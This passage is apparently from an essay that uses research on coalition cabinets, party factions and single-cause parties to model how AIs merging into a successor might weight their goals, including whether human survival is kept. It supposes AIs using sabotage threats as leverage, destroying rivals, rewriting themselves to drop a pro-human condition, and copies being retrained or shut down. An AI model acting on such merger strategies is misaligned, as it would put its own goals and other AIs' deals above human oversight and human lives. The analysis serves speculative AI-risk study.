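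These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a fixed term, because presidential and parliamentary countries differ in many other ways. The data include only one parliamentary country in the Americas, so it is hard to compare the two systems within that region. Bormann and colleagues found that prime ministers' parties outside postwar Western Europe usually get a bonus too, even though parliament can dismiss the prime minister. The power to dismiss a leader may limit the leader's share, but it doesn't guarantee small parties a bonus.

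### When parliament can dismiss a leader, but not easily

Parliamentary countries differ in how hard it is to remove a government, so they allow a comparison that doesn't involve presidents. In Denmark, a majority of the members who vote is enough to remove one. In Germany, more than half of all members must vote against the government and agree on a new chancellor. Some countries also require the votes of more than half of all members before a government can take office.

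In *Portfolio Allocation in Parliamentary Governments*, Rasch, Forum and Bucur examined how these rules affected 569 coalition governments in 30 countries from 1945 to 2014. The prime minister's party got more ministries than other parties would with the same number of seats when both taking office and removing a government required more than half of all members, but it had no clear advantage when neither did. They argue that a prime minister gives partners extra ministries to keep a fragile coalition together, and has less need to do so if the coalition is hard to break. Partners may also accept fewer ministries if they can expect to keep them longer.

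Most of the strict rules are in newer democracies in Eastern Europe, where parties may behave differently for other reasons. Israel and Belgium are more informative because they changed their rules. The table shows the average share of the coalition's seats that the prime minister's party contributed and the share of ministries it received. The last column gives the share of ministries that Warwick and Druckman's line for Western Europe would predict from the seats.

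| Country and period | Seats | Ministries | Predicted ministries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1948 to 1996 | 69 percent | 66 percent | 62 percent |
| Israel, 1996 to 2003 | 39 percent | 52 percent | 38 percent |
| Israel, from 2003 | 47 percent | 54 percent | 44 percent |
| Belgium, before the 1993 reform | 47 percent | 40 percent | 44 percent |
| Belgium, after the reform | 27 percent | 29 percent | 28 percent |

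Israel raised the threshold for removing a government in 1996 and let voters elect the prime minister directly. The prime minister's party then got 14 points more than the line predicts, up from 4. When Israel ended direct elections in 2003 but kept the higher threshold, the gap shrank to 10 points. Belgium's reform also raised the threshold for removal, and the leading party went from getting seven points less than its share of seats to getting two points more. But leading parties had become much smaller by then, which accounts for almost half of the Belgian change, based on the line. Party size does not easily explain Israel's results, but with only two countries, other political changes could account for part of the difference.

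Rasch and colleagues cite a study of French regional governments, which councils can't remove by a vote of no confidence. The leading party had an advantage there too.

### What a threat would be worth in a merger

African autocrats divided posts roughly in proportion to population, although no parliament could reliably dismiss them. Elected presidents, who are also safe from parliament, usually took more than their party's proportional share. The comparison is imprecise because the African data measure strength by population and the presidential data by seats. But it suggests that leaders share power when somebody can remove or hurt them, by a vote or by force. A president with a secure term has less to fear from his partners than an autocrat has from his generals.

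If so, proportional weights don't require AIs to value fairness or have a custom of dividing things proportionally. They could result from each AI's ability to do harm. But the African shares are proportional to population because most groups could do harm roughly in proportion to their numbers. Liberia was an exception. Americo-Liberians, whose ancestors were freed American slaves, were about 4 percent of the population but held about half of the cabinet posts on average from 1960 until a coup in 1980. They had foreign support and a large military advantage. Similarly, a small AI that was very good at sabotage could get far more weight than its share of computing power would suggest, while one with more computers but no way to hurt anyone could get less.

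An AI that cares about humans might be bad at making threats. In the African model, a leader is less generous when a war would be more destructive, because the rebels would suffer from it too. If a war between AIs would probably kill most people, the AI that wanted to protect them would have the most to lose by starting one, so the others could reasonably expect it to back down. Those deaths would not deter an AI that cared only about making paperclips after the war. The AI that wanted to protect people could try to commit itself in advance to fighting, but then humans would be in danger whenever the others misjudged it.

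An African president can take a ministry back, so his allies need to remain a threat to him for as long as they want to keep it. In a complete merger, a weak AI would need to remain a threat only until the handover. But if the merger happened in stages, the weak AI might give up its hardware while a strong one could still change the successor. The weak AI would then be like a small party under a president who has just become harder to remove. It should therefore insist that all the AIs give up control at the same time, or that it do so last.

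### If a party can neither harm nor help

In the African model, posts are perfectly divisible, so rounding can't explain why the smallest groups get nothing. Strong AIs in a merger might likewise leave out a weak one because they are already safe without it.

An excluded group in Africa has some chance of being included under the next leader, and in the model this hope keeps it from revolting. A merged AI might never have a successor. Suppose a revolt would destroy a tenth of the posts' value. If we then reduce the yearly chance of a new leader from 11.5 percent to 1 percent, the leader has to include 98 percent of the population instead of 76 percent. If the chance is zero, the leader has to include everyone, because excluded groups would have nothing to lose by revolting.

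This result offers a weak AI little reassurance, because it follows from two assumptions that probably wouldn't hold among AIs. In the model, rebels who lose are no worse off than other outsiders, whereas a defeated AI could lose its hardware and any people it was protecting. Francois and colleagues also assume that a revolt would harm the leader so much that he will always give potential rebels enough to prevent one. This makes sense when the rebels are a fifth of the population, but strong AIs facing an opponent with a one-in-a-million chance of winning might accept the risk or destroy the opponent first.

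Presidents give ministries even to parties that can't remove them, because they want those parties' votes for their laws. A weak AI might similarly be useful to the others because it knows something they don't, or because it can check the successor's code for AIs that don't trust each other. But it would have to agree with them on its goal's weight before doing the work, and they would offer less if they could manage without it, as a president with strong powers does. If they didn't need its help and it posed no danger to them, its goal would get only whatever weight they wanted to give it for their own reasons.

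## Factions inside governing parties in Italy and Japan

Strong AIs might still give weight to human welfare if they had a slight pro-human preference of their own. Each AI would have to advance that preference while negotiating over many other things. A faction, an organized group inside a party, similarly relies on its party's leaders to deal with other parties. Factions may therefore be a better guide than small parties to how such a preference would fare.

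A party that enters government has to divide its ministries among its own politicians. In Italy and Japan, party factions have been organized enough that researchers can tell which faction each minister belonged to and check whether Gamson's law also holds inside parties.

### Italy's Christian Democrats

Christian Democracy (DC) governed Italy, alone or with partners, for more than four decades after the Second World War. Its factions competed at party congresses for seats on a National Council, which gave a public count of each faction's strength. Mershon (2001), in *Party Factions and Coalition Government*, compared these seats with the posts each faction received. Across 145 cases, each of them one faction in one government, an extra 10 percentage points of council seats brought a faction 7.8 more points of the party's ministers, almost the same rate as for parties in Western European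 coalitions. For junior ministers, the gain was 10.5 points across 74 cases. This is almost fully proportional, perhaps because a party has more junior posts to divide, so rounding matters less.

Ministries followed faction size less closely once the party congress began to elect the DC's leader directly. Leaders had previously depended on the faction representatives who chose them in committee, and direct election gave them their own mandate and more freedom to choose ministers. Mershon thought this change mattered more than the party's switch to proportional voting for the council. Mershon also reported in *Contending Models of Portfolio Allocation and Office Payoffs to Party Factions* (2001) that the faction in the middle of the party's left-right spectrum got more than its proportional share of ministries.

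### Small factions get less than small parties

Ceron (2014), in *Gamson rule not for all*, studied a wider range of Italian parties and again found that factions received posts roughly in proportion to their strength. His data cover 331 cases, about half of them from the DC, across nine parties and 49 governments. He identified factions by the motions they put to party congresses and measured their strength by their seats on the party's governing body, or by congress votes when seat numbers were missing. He counted ministers as members of a faction if they had signed its motion.

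The average faction had 29 percent of the seats, and around that size an extra percentage point of seats brought slightly more than one extra percentage point of ministers. Smaller factions did worse. The table shows how Ceron's simplest model would divide a party's ministers among factions with 60, 30 and 10 percent of the seats, and how the log-ratio model would divide a cabinet among parties of the same relative sizes.

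| Share of seats | Ministers for a party in a coalition | Ministers for a faction in an Italian party |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 53 percent | 69 percent |
| 30 percent | 32 percent | 24 percent |
| 10 percent | 15 percent | 8 percent |

The smallest faction gets about half as much as the smallest party. Part of the difference arises because the Italian data include factions that got no ministers, while studies of coalitions leave out parties without ministries. In about 40 percent of the Italian cases, the faction got either none of its party's ministers or all of them. The model's S-shaped curve also has to flatten near zero, so it is unreliable for factions much smaller than a tenth of the party. Still, there is no sign in these data that small factions get the bonus that small parties do.

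The party leader's faction got a share of ministers about 10 percentage points larger than that of another faction the same size, but only when the government had a comfortable majority in parliament. When the majority was thin, a few angry deputies could bring the government down, so the leader had less freedom to favor his own faction. Ceron found no separate advantage for the middle faction in these data after accounting for the leader's faction. Leaders tended to come from the middle faction, which may be why Mershon found that it got more than its share of ministers.

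Ceron also estimated how far each faction's policy views were from the party's center. By his estimates, the further a faction was from the center, the more ministers it got if it held more than about a quarter of the seats, and the fewer it got if it held less. Ceron's explanation is that a faction that dislikes the party's policies gains little by staying, so its threat to leave is believable. The leader gives a large faction more ministers to keep it in the party, but the party can do without a small one.

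This suggests that a slight pro-human preference might fare poorly in an AI whose other goals have nothing to do with humans. The preference would resemble a faction that is both small and far from the center, and those factions did worst in Italy.

### Japan's Liberal Democrats

Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has governed for most of the time since its founding in 1955. For decades its president almost automatically became prime minister, and factions existed largely to win that post for their leaders. Leiserson (1968), in *Factions and Coalitions in One-Party Japan*, described how prime ministers used cabinet posts to reward the factions that had voted for them, win over others and soften the hostility of the rest.

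The LDP had no equivalent of the DC's council seats, so Leiserson had to estimate each faction's strength. He collected about 50 estimates of membership from newspapers and yearbooks, covering 12 dates, and averaged the estimates for each date. To predict who would get which posts, he adjusted the head counts slightly for each faction's money and for the leanings of LDP members who belonged to no faction. Reporters and politicians warned him that the official figures on money were unreliable.

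A reshuffle in 1967 shows how a leader can use posts to weaken a faction he depends on. In June of that year, Leiserson concluded that Miki Takeo's faction would decide the next leadership election, because it could give a majority to either of two rival blocs. In December, Prime Minister Sato Eisaku gave senior posts to figures from the main opposing factions while keeping his allies in office. Those factions could now consider supporting him, so he had several ways to reach a majority and Miki's choice no longer determined the result. A weak AI that held the balance between two strong ones could lose its leverage in the same way if one strong AI made the other a better offer.

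*Portfolio Allocation as Leadership Strategy* (Ono 2012) examined LDP cabinets from 1960 to 2007 and found that the division of posts was often not proportional and varied a great deal over time. Leaders gave up more posts when rivals inside the party were better able to challenge them. This fits the Italian evidence that leaders gave up posts to protect themselves against damage, and the evidence from African cabinets that safer leaders kept more for their own group.

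How the LDP chose its leader also seems to have affected how it divided posts, as it did in Italy. Junko Kato and a colleague argued in 2006 that the winning side took most of the posts when the party chose its leader by vote, and that posts were spread more evenly after factions began to negotiate over the leadership in the 1980s. Other scholars attribute the more even spread to a norm of sharing that factions developed over years of dealing with one another, or to their threats to leave.

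LDP factions could credibly threaten to leave the party. One broke away in 1993, and the LDP lost power for the first time in its history. Horiuchi and Tay argue that the faction's members left because the party had marginalized them and they had little chance of regaining influence.

More recent cabinets also vary in how closely posts match faction size. Tokyo Review (2018) judged that Prime Minister Abe Shinzo handed out posts roughly in proportion after winning the party's leadership election in 2018. His own faction, the Hosoda faction, had 23 percent of the party's members of parliament and got 22.2 percent of the posts. The Japan Times (2021) judged that Kishida Fumio used his first cabinet in 2021 to reward allies, return favors and snub rivals.

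Most of the factions dissolved in early 2024 after a fundraising scandal. *Demise of Factions Boosts Prime Minister Kishida’s Prospects, Clouding LDP Outlook* describes how this strengthened Kishida inside the party, although he gave up the leadership that September. His successor, Ishiba Shigeru, then sidelined politicians from the former Abe faction, as *Ishiba Moves to Marginalize Abe Camp* reports. The loss of its organization may not be why the group lost its posts, since many of its members had been caught up in the scandal, which gave Ishiba a separate reason to pass them over, and Kishida had snubbed rivals while the factions still existed.

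LDP factions are an imperfect model for a preference. Leiserson noted that most of them were divided on policy and didn't try to set a policy line for their members. They competed for posts, so the Japanese evidence shows how organized groups obtain posts but little about whether a cause survives inside a party. Italian factions are a closer model because they put written motions to party congresses.

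### How factions could explain Gamson's law

A faction that can bring down a government matters to its party's coalition partners as well as to the party's leader. Cox's model in *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson’s Law* therefore includes in the coalition talks every party or faction that could deprive the coalition of its majority.

A simplified calculation shows why this leads to nearly proportional shares. In the earlier example, party A has 60 seats, party B has 20 and a majority is 76, so their coalition can lose at most four deputies and keep its majority. If only whole parties could leave, each party would get half the ministries.

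But any five deputies who left together would also end the majority. A has enough deputies for 12 such groups and B for four. Suppose each group gets an equal share of the ministries for staying, and each party's leadership also gets one such share, since it could take the whole party out of the government. A then receives 13 shares and B receives five, so B gets 5/18 of the ministries, or about 28 percent. This is slightly more than its 25 percent of the seats.

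The shares given to groups make the result nearly proportional, because a party with three times as many deputies has three times as many groups. The shares given to leaderships produce the small-party bonus, because each party gets one regardless of size. If deputies can organize only in larger groups, fewer groups receive shares and the bonus grows.

| Who can leave | Payments to A | Payments to B | B's share of ministries |
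|---|---|---|---|
| Whole parties only | 1 | 1 | 50 percent |
| Parties and groups of ten deputies | 7 | 3 | 30 percent |
| Parties and groups of five deputies | 13 | 5 | 28 percent |

In general, this simplified version gives

party's share of ministries = (1 + groups in the party) ÷ (number of parties + groups in all parties)

With three parties and 12 groups among them, a party's share is 0.067 plus 0.80 times its seat share. This is almost exactly the line that Warwick and Druckman fitted to real governments, but the match isn't strong evidence. Choosing 12 groups sets the slope, and the intercept then follows because the shares must add up to 100 percent. The calculation does show that even a modest number of groups inside parties would be enough to produce the pattern.

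Cox's own model derives the shares from bargaining instead of assuming equal rewards, and it also covers governments that need more or less than a bare majority. Cox reports that it fits real cabinets better than Browne and Franklin's standard regression, although the flaws that Martin and Vanberg found in that regression make it easy to beat. The model also predicts that shares should be more proportional where voters choose individual candidates instead of party lists. Deputies who win votes in their own name depend less on their leaders, so presumably smaller groups of them can credibly threaten to leave. The data supported this prediction, which is a more interesting test than the comparison with the regression.

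If Cox is right, parties get ministries in proportion to their seats because large parties are not single agents. An AI with one goal might be a single agent. Two AIs that each acted as one would fall in the first row of the table, where size doesn't matter and the weaker one gets half, provided the merger needed both of them and they would do equally badly without it. Cox's explanation for proportionality would apply again if the strong AI consisted of many copies that could each refuse to take part. The weak AI would therefore do better with a united partner than with a divided one.

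In Cox's model, a group inside a party has a claim only if it can act separately from the party. An AI that acts as a unit contains no such group, so under this model a slight pro-human preference inside the strong AI would have no claim of its own.

### A preference without members

A faction's members can vote against the party's leaders or leave the party, and the faction's leader can threaten either. If an AI with a slight pro-human preference accepts a merger that ignores humans, no part of it leaves. The preference might still have some influence on the merger's terms if the AI worked less well on projects that went against it, as resentful deputies might. The limited evidence from current language models suggests that they don't do this. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did equally good work whether it benefited an outcome they ranked high or low.

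Still, an AI has a reason to bargain for a slight preference even without a threat, because the preference is part of what the AI itself wants, whereas a party leader may support a faction's cause only to prevent a split. But the AI also has other things to bargain for. If human survival has a hundredth of the weight in its goal, it should be willing to give up that demand for any concession worth more than a hundredth. Another AI would offer such a concession only if keeping humans alive would hinder its own goals more than the concession would. How much a slight preference can secure in bargaining is disputed.

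The preference for keeping humans alive would be safer if the other AI shared it. Neither AI would then need to make a concession to the other to keep humans alive, and dropping humans from the combined goal would make sense only if both preferred what they could do with the resources saved. Similarly, a faction doesn't have to threaten its party over something that everyone in the coalition wants. A weak preference shared by every strong AI could therefore protect humans better than a somewhat stronger one held by a single AI, even though no AI would be negotiating mainly for humans in either case.

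Whether a slight preference survived would also depend on how the AIs combined their goals. It would survive if they averaged their complete utility functions, but it could be lost if they instead listed aims for the successor and none of them thought it worth including. A slight preference might also be hard to find in a neural network, especially if the AI's choices are as inconsistent as those Ajayi and colleagues found in current models. An AI that wanted to preserve such a preference would have to identify and state it before the handover.

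Developers could protect an AI's concern for humans more firmly by making it a condition of any deal. An AI that refused every merger whose successor might let humans die would put all its power behind that demand, however little weight human survival had in the rest of its goal. The other AIs would have to believe the refusal was genuine, and they might leave the AI out if they could merge safely without it. The condition would also have to be hard for the AI to remove, because an AI that cared only slightly about humans might prefer to rewrite itself if the condition blocked a beneficial merger.

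An AI system's concern for humans might even have a real faction behind it. A system made up of many copies could include some that cared much more about humans than the others did and controlled something the merger needed, such as part of the hardware. The Italian evidence suggests that these copies would need to control enough for their refusal to damage the merger, since Italian leaders gave little to small groups with unusual aims. They would also face a danger that Italian factions didn't, because the rest of the system might be able to retrain them or shut them down before the talks began.

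## Green and other single-cause parties: from ministries to policy

A weak AI that cared only about humans might not need much weight if the merged AI did the one thing it wanted. Single-cause parties are in a similar position. A farmers' party with a tenth of a coalition's seats may be content with two ministries out of 20 if one of them is agriculture, and might value four others less. Such a party cares less about how many ministries it gets than about which ones it gets and whether holding them changes policy.

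### Farmers' parties and the agriculture ministry

To test whether parties get the ministries they care about, researchers first need to know which ministries each party wants. Inferring this from the ministries it received would be circular. Budge and Keman (1990), in *New concerns for coalition theory*, instead used the history of each type of party to predict which ministries it would want, then checked these predictions against postwar cabinets.

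Agrarian parties, which defended farmers and the countryside against the towns, took 83 percent of the 65 agriculture-related ministries in the governments they joined in five countries. They took 94 percent in Finland, 100 percent in Sweden, 70 percent in Norway, 66 percent in Denmark and 50 percent in Ireland, although the Irish figure covers only four ministries. They got a proportional share of the cabinet less often, as their share of ministries was within five percentage points of their share of seats only about half the time. It showed no general tendency to be too high or too low.

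Budge and Keman give two reasons why agrarian parties did so well. These parties made the agriculture ministry a condition of joining any government, and their partners usually had no strong reason to refuse. If parties have already agreed to share ministries fairly and only one wants agriculture, the others gain nothing by withholding it.

However, none of these governments included an agrarian party that its partners could have done without, so the data can't test Budge and Keman's expectation that a dominant party with a dispensable partner would take whatever it wanted first. An agrarian party that couldn't get the agriculture ministry would also probably have stayed in opposition, which would have kept it out of the data. The 83 percent figure therefore covers only parties that others needed and that had accepted a deal.

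Other single-cause parties had mixed results. Israel's National Religious Party got the ministry of religious affairs 80 percent of the time. Denmark's small Christian People's Party got none of the ministries that Budge and Keman expected it to want.

In their data, no green party had yet joined a national government. When Greens first entered the national governments of Finland, Italy, France, Germany and Belgium between 1995 and 1999, a Green minister took charge of the environment in all five. This fits a wider pattern in Western Europe. *Who Gets What in Coalition Governments?* (Bäck, Debus and Dumont, 2011) found that parties were more likely to get the ministries whose subjects they had emphasized in their manifestos. *Do Political Parties Value Government Portfolios Symmetrically?* (Jha) found that between 1965 and 2018 left-wing politicians were more likely to run labor, health and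 the environment, and right-wing politicians were more likely to run defense, justice and agriculture.

### How both partners can gain

Parties with different priorities can both do better if each takes the ministries it values most. Suppose a large party and a green party are dividing the ministries of industry and the environment. Each party spreads 100 points over the two ministries according to how much it wants to control each one.

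| Party | Industry | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Large party | 90 | 10 |
| Green party | 20 | 80 |

If the two parties ran both ministries jointly, with equal control, each would get 50 points. If the large party instead gives up the environment ministry and the green party gives up the industry ministry, the large party gets 90 points and the green party 80. Both are better off, which we can see without comparing one party's points with the other's. This gain comes entirely from their different priorities and requires no generosity from either party. If both gave industry 90 points, one could gain only at the other's expense.

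The large party could still pretend to care about the environment ministry and ask for a concession in return for giving it up. The green party gains 30 points from the exchange, so it would concede anything worth up to that amount. Budge and Keman describe a related incentive. A party with no declared preferences risks getting the ministries that nobody else wants, so every party has a reason to develop preferences.

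A strong AI that knew how much a weak one cared about humans could likewise pretend to have important plans for the Earth and demand concessions from the weak AI in exchange for dropping them. The weak AI might have to give up nearly everything else it wanted. If it wanted only human survival, it would lose little by agreeing, but an AI that also wanted people to have a large share of the universe could lose a great deal.

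A successor that maximized a weighted average would make such exchanges without further bargaining. It would favor a minor goal wherever the benefit to that goal, multiplied by its weight, exceeded the weighted loss to the others. In this respect a merged AI might serve a single cause better than a cabinet does, because ministers have to find these exchanges and agree on terms.

### Picking ministries in turn

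Specializing is harder when both parties want the same ministry. Ecker, Meyer and Müller (2015), in *The distribution of individual cabinet positions in coalition governments*, modeled the talks as a series of turns in which each party picks its favorite remaining ministry. Their data covered 2,366 posts in 146 coalition governments from 15 European countries. They estimated each party's preferences from expert ratings of each ministry's general importance and from the attention the party's manifesto gave to the ministry's subject.

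This model predicted the right party for about 72 percent of the posts, compared with about 59 percent for a model that treated each post as a separate decision. That is a difference of roughly two posts in a typical cabinet of 16. Parties seemed to care about both prestige and their own issues.

Larger parties may also get to choose earlier. The D'Hondt method, which Northern Ireland uses to allocate ministries, divides each party's seats by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the next pick to the party with the highest remaining number. Suppose two parties have 90 and 10 seats. The large party's first eight numbers run from 90 down to 11.25, all higher than the small party's 10, so the large party picks at least eight ministries before the small party picks one.

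A small party that wants only the environment ministry loses nothing by waiting if the large party ranks that ministry 12th, but will miss out on it if the large party ranks it fifth. Ecker and colleagues note that the order of choosing wouldn't matter if the two parties wanted completely different ministries. Their evidence that large parties choose first is thin, because D'Hondt predicted 72.3 percent of posts correctly and alternating between parties predicted 70.8 percent.

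Waiting would be more dangerous for a weak AI. With a millionth of the total power, it would make its first pick after about a million other picks, and the Earth would probably be taken by then because the AIs' first factories and computers would already be there. The weak AI should therefore make human survival a condition of joining, as agrarian parties did with agriculture, and leave the division of everything else for later.

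### The French Greens in 2012

A small party can get extra ministries without getting the one that matters most to its cause. When the Socialist Jean-Marc Ayrault formed a French government in May 2012, the Greens held about 2 percent of the coalition's seats. Their proportional share of the 35 posts would have been 0.7, but they got two, or 5.7 percent of the cabinet, an apparent bonus of 3.7 percentage points.

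The Greens' two posts were very unequal, ranking 7th and 31st in the government. The decree appointing a French government lists its members in order of rank, and Bucur, in *In coalitions, parties tend to receive their proportional share of ministries*, used these lists to measure each post's importance. Turning ranks into values requires a choice of scale, so the table compares valuing all posts equally with two simple alternatives. In one, value falls in equal steps from 35 for the first post to 1 for the last. In the other, a post's value is 1 divided by its rank.

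| Value of posts | 7th post | 31st post | Greens' share of cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent | 5.7 percent |
| Falling in equal steps | 4.6 percent | 0.8 percent | 5.4 percent |
| One divided by rank | 3.4 percent | 0.8 percent | 4.2 percent |

On either weighted scale, the second post adds less than one percentage point. Bucur uses the case to show how extra posts of little importance can make a small party seem to get a bonus, and reports that weighting nearly eliminates the bonus across French governments since 1959. But the Greens' weighted share of posts is still at least twice their share of seats, because their first post was rated much higher than average. Bucur also warns that the same negotiations determine both who gets each post and how it ranks, so a high rank may reflect the strength of the politician who holds the post.

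A ministry can also be prestigious without being useful to a party's cause. The Greens got housing and international development, while a Socialist got the environment. A month later, the Socialists and their closest allies won enough seats to govern without the Greens, and they kept the environment ministry. Budge and Keman would have expected this for a partner the largest party didn't need, although one government is hardly a test.

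### From the right ministry to policy

Budge and Keman thought that coalition partners would largely let one another run their own ministries as they chose, since each benefits from this. They compared policy with party control in coalition governments from 1965 to the early 1980s, counting each country in each year as one case. Spending on welfare, health and education was in the upper two of four levels in 77 percent of cases where socialists dominated the social ministries, compared with 29 percent where conservatives did.

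Socialists may govern more often in countries with large welfare states, so the ministers may not have caused the difference. The conservative figure comes from only 14 cases, several of them probably consecutive years of the same government. The comparison is consistent with ministers having some influence over policy, but we can't use it to measure how much.

A minister's influence also depends on how centralized the government is. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2015) found in *Greener governments* that the environment minister's party influenced environmental policy in decentralized governments, where ministers have more independence. In centralized ones, the prime minister's party mattered instead. A merged AI with one combined goal would be more centralized than any cabinet, so putting a subsystem in charge of human welfare would achieve little if the rest of the AI could overrule it.

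Fulfilled election pledges measure more directly whether parties get what they want. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Robert Thomson, Terry Royed, Elin Naurin and colleagues followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties governing alone were the most likely to fulfill their pledges. Within coalitions, a party was more likely to fulfill a pledge if it held the post of prime minister or if another governing party had made a similar pledge. Junior partners were therefore at a disadvantage, however many ministries they had relative to their seats.

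Parties carry out pledges more often when their coalition partners share them, which fits the idea that a slight pro-human preference would be safer if several strong AIs had it. But shared pledges may also be easier or more popular, which would make parties more likely to carry them out anyway. Counting pledges is also a poor way to judge a single-cause party. A green party that closes every coal plant but breaks ten promises about other things will look like a failure, though its voters may be delighted.

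There is no agreed way to measure what share of policy a party received. Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason point out that parties can easily apply a proportional rule only to things they can count. Such a rule therefore suits ministries better than an asylum law, which parties can't divide into countable shares.

Surveys can be used to estimate the weight each party has in a coalition's position, although they measure only what voters think. Bowler and colleagues used surveys from Austria, Germany and Sweden in which people placed parties, and coalitions those parties might form, on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. If someone puts a large party at 6, a small one at 2 and their coalition at 5, the coalition is three-quarters of the way from the small party to the large one. The voter has in effect given the large party a weight of 75 percent and the small one 25 percent, much like the weights in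 a merged AI's goal.

Small parties' weights were almost always larger than their share of the coalition's votes. In Germany, voters placed a coalition of the Christian Democrats and the much smaller Free Democrats closer to the Free Democrats than a vote-weighted average would, by 12 percent of the distance between the two parties. The answers don't seem to have been random guesses. When Swedish voters placed one coalition twice, four months apart, 43 percent gave the same number both times and about 85 percent were within one point of their first answer.

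Before an election, these voters predicted what a coalition would do, and nobody compared their answers with later policy. They may have been right about small parties, or they may have noticed when a small party won a public fight and missed the routine decisions it lost. The surveys don't show that a small party's goals have more influence than its size would suggest.

### The Sweden Democrats without ministries

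After Sweden's 2022 election, the Sweden Democrats, a far-right party known mainly for opposing immigration, gained a large say over policy without holding any ministries. The Moderates, Christian Democrats and Liberals formed a government with 103 of the 349 seats. Gotkowska explains in *Sweden's new government* that they relied on the Sweden Democrats' 73 seats, but that smaller center-right parties refused to have the party in the cabinet. Together the four parties had 176 seats, one more than they needed for a majority. If all four had joined the cabinet and divided it strictly in proportion to their seats, the Sweden Democrats would have received about 41 percent of the ministries.

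Instead they signed a detailed program called the Tidö Agreement. The Government of Sweden's *The Government's political priorities* (2022) lists its six joint projects, on the economy, crime, migration, climate and energy, health care, and schools. According to the text quoted by Euronews (2022), parties outside the government would have "full and equal influence" on these projects. The Sweden Democrats also got the chairs of four parliamentary committees and political staff inside the Government Offices (The Brussels Times, *New Swedish government with support of far-right party takes on socio-economic problems*). Those staff presumably helped the party check that ministers kept to the deal.

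The four parties agreed to tighten asylum law to the "minimum level" that European Union law and other treaties allow, The Local (2022) reported. Ministries and written agreements can substitute for each other. Ecker and colleagues cite Bäck, Debus and Dumont as showing that parties use both to control what a government does. The Sweden Democrats relied on the written agreement.

The party's effect on outcomes is harder to judge. The number of people seeking and receiving asylum fell dramatically, but Fondation Robert Schuman's *General election in Sweden* (2026) notes that the decline began under the Social Democrats, after immigration peaked in 2015 and 2016. The party's partners also may not have given up much. A student thesis, *Moderaternas inflytande i Tidöavtalet*, compared the agreement with the Moderates' manifesto and found that the agreement included most of the manifesto. If so,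 the Sweden Democrats may have gained a lot partly because the Moderates wanted similar things or didn't mind conceding them.

The party could enforce the agreement because the government continued to need its votes to stay in office. A weak AI could similarly let a merger go ahead in exchange for written guarantees, without having its goal included in the average. But it would lose its leverage at the handover, so the guarantees would have to be part of the successor's goal.

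Sweden's next government shows how quickly such a position can change. In April 2026, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said that the Sweden Democrats would get important ministries in a majority government after the September election, according to Reuters' *Swedish PM Kristersson's Moderates party wants to form majority government* (2026). But the four parties together won only 173 seats, the Swedish Election Authority's *Results of the 2026 elections to the Riksdag* (2026) shows. The Centre Party, which began as a farmers' party, then left the center-left bloc and joined Kristersson. It did so after the Sweden Democrats dropped their demand for cabinet seats, a political scientist explains in ABC News' *Sweden's parliament hands Kristersson a new term* (2026).

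The cabinet that took office on December 4 follows the usual pattern almost exactly. The table combines official seat totals with ministry counts from Demokraatti's *Ruotsi sai uuden porvarihallituksen* (2026). The last column applies the log-ratio model's average slope to the four governing parties.

| Party | Seats | Ministries | Log-ratio model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates | 70 | 11 | 10.8 |
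| Centre Party | 25 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Christian Democrats | 22 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Liberals | 19 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Sweden Democrats | 62 | 0 | Not in the cabinet |

The Sweden Democrats had more seats than any two of the Moderates' three partners combined, and they could have stopped Kristersson from taking office. Sveriges riksdag's *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026) lists 158 votes against him, with 175 needed to block him, and 61 Sweden Democrats abstaining. If those 61 had voted no, he would have lost. But they might then have faced a center-left government or a new election, which could have hurt their cause. Like the Czech SPD, they had little use for the threat to stop a government.

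### When the cause gets in the way

A partner that hardly cares about a small party's cause loses little by giving way on it. The exchange fails when the cause obstructs something the partner badly wants. In the earlier example, suppose the environment minister could block the large party's new factories. The large party might then value the environment ministry at 60 points and industry at only 40. If the green party took environment and the large party took industry, the green party would still get 80 points, but the large party would get 40, less than the 50 it would get if they ran both ministries jointly.

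The two parties could still make a deal if the large party kept some control over the environment ministry, such as the power to approve factories. The large party would need more than a sixth of the control to do better than under joint management. If it valued the ministry at 80 points, as the green party did, no division could make both parties better off than joint management.

*Disagreement, issue salience and portfolio allocation* (Greene and Jensen, 2016) describes a problem for parties with extreme positions. They most want the ministry for their main issue, but partners with very different views on that issue are especially reluctant to let them have it. If the issue is important enough to both sides, they may not govern together.

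A green party can reach this limit even after joining a government. The Finnish Greens left the government in 2002 and again in 2014 because their partners backed new nuclear reactors. Both governments continued without them and kept supporting the reactors. Leaving may have protected the Greens' reputation with voters, but it gave them no influence over the reactor decisions.

Whether strong AIs would treat human survival as a small concession depends on what the weak AI asked for. Keeping people alive might take so few resources that the strong AIs would barely notice. Keeping industry off the Earth from the start could delay their expansion when they were most eager to begin, and a right to veto dangerous projects could interfere with almost anything they wanted to do. The weak AI would have a better chance if it first asked for the minimum people needed to survive and bargained over everything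 else separately.

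## A merger of two AIs, worked with numbers

Suppose two AIs merge, one bringing 99.9 percent of their combined power and the other 0.1 percent. They agree that each goal's weight will match its owner's share of the power, so the weak AI's goal has a weight of 0.001. With that weight, the weak AI could get nothing or everything it wants, depending on what it wants and how the successor combines the two goals.

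This example assumes that the AIs' weights equal their power. If the AIs instead followed the average slope for Western European cabinets, the weak AI's weight would be about 0.007, which would change the numbers below but not the pattern.

### Adding the goals

In Dai's proposal, the successor maximizes a weighted average of the two utility functions. Let x be the share of all resources that it spends on the weak AI's goal. Suppose both goals are linear, so that twice the resources are exactly twice as good, and each AI scores an outcome 1 if its goal gets everything and 0 if it gets nothing. The successor then maximizes

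0.001 × x + 0.999 × (1 − x) = 0.999 − 0.998 × x

This total falls as x rises, so the successor sets x to zero and the weak AI's goal gets nothing. The goal would still get nothing at a weight of 0.49 but would get everything at 0.51. At exactly 0.5, every division scores the same. A weak AI that could keep its 0.1 percent by staying out should refuse this merger.

Now suppose the weak AI wants only to keep humans alive. It scores an outcome 1 if they survive and 0 if they don't. Their survival takes a share c of all resources away from the strong AI's goal. The successor compares two totals:

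humans survive: 0.001 + 0.999 × (1 − c)

humans die: 0.999

Humans survive if c is less than about 0.001001. For any weight w, the condition is

c < w ÷ (1 − w)

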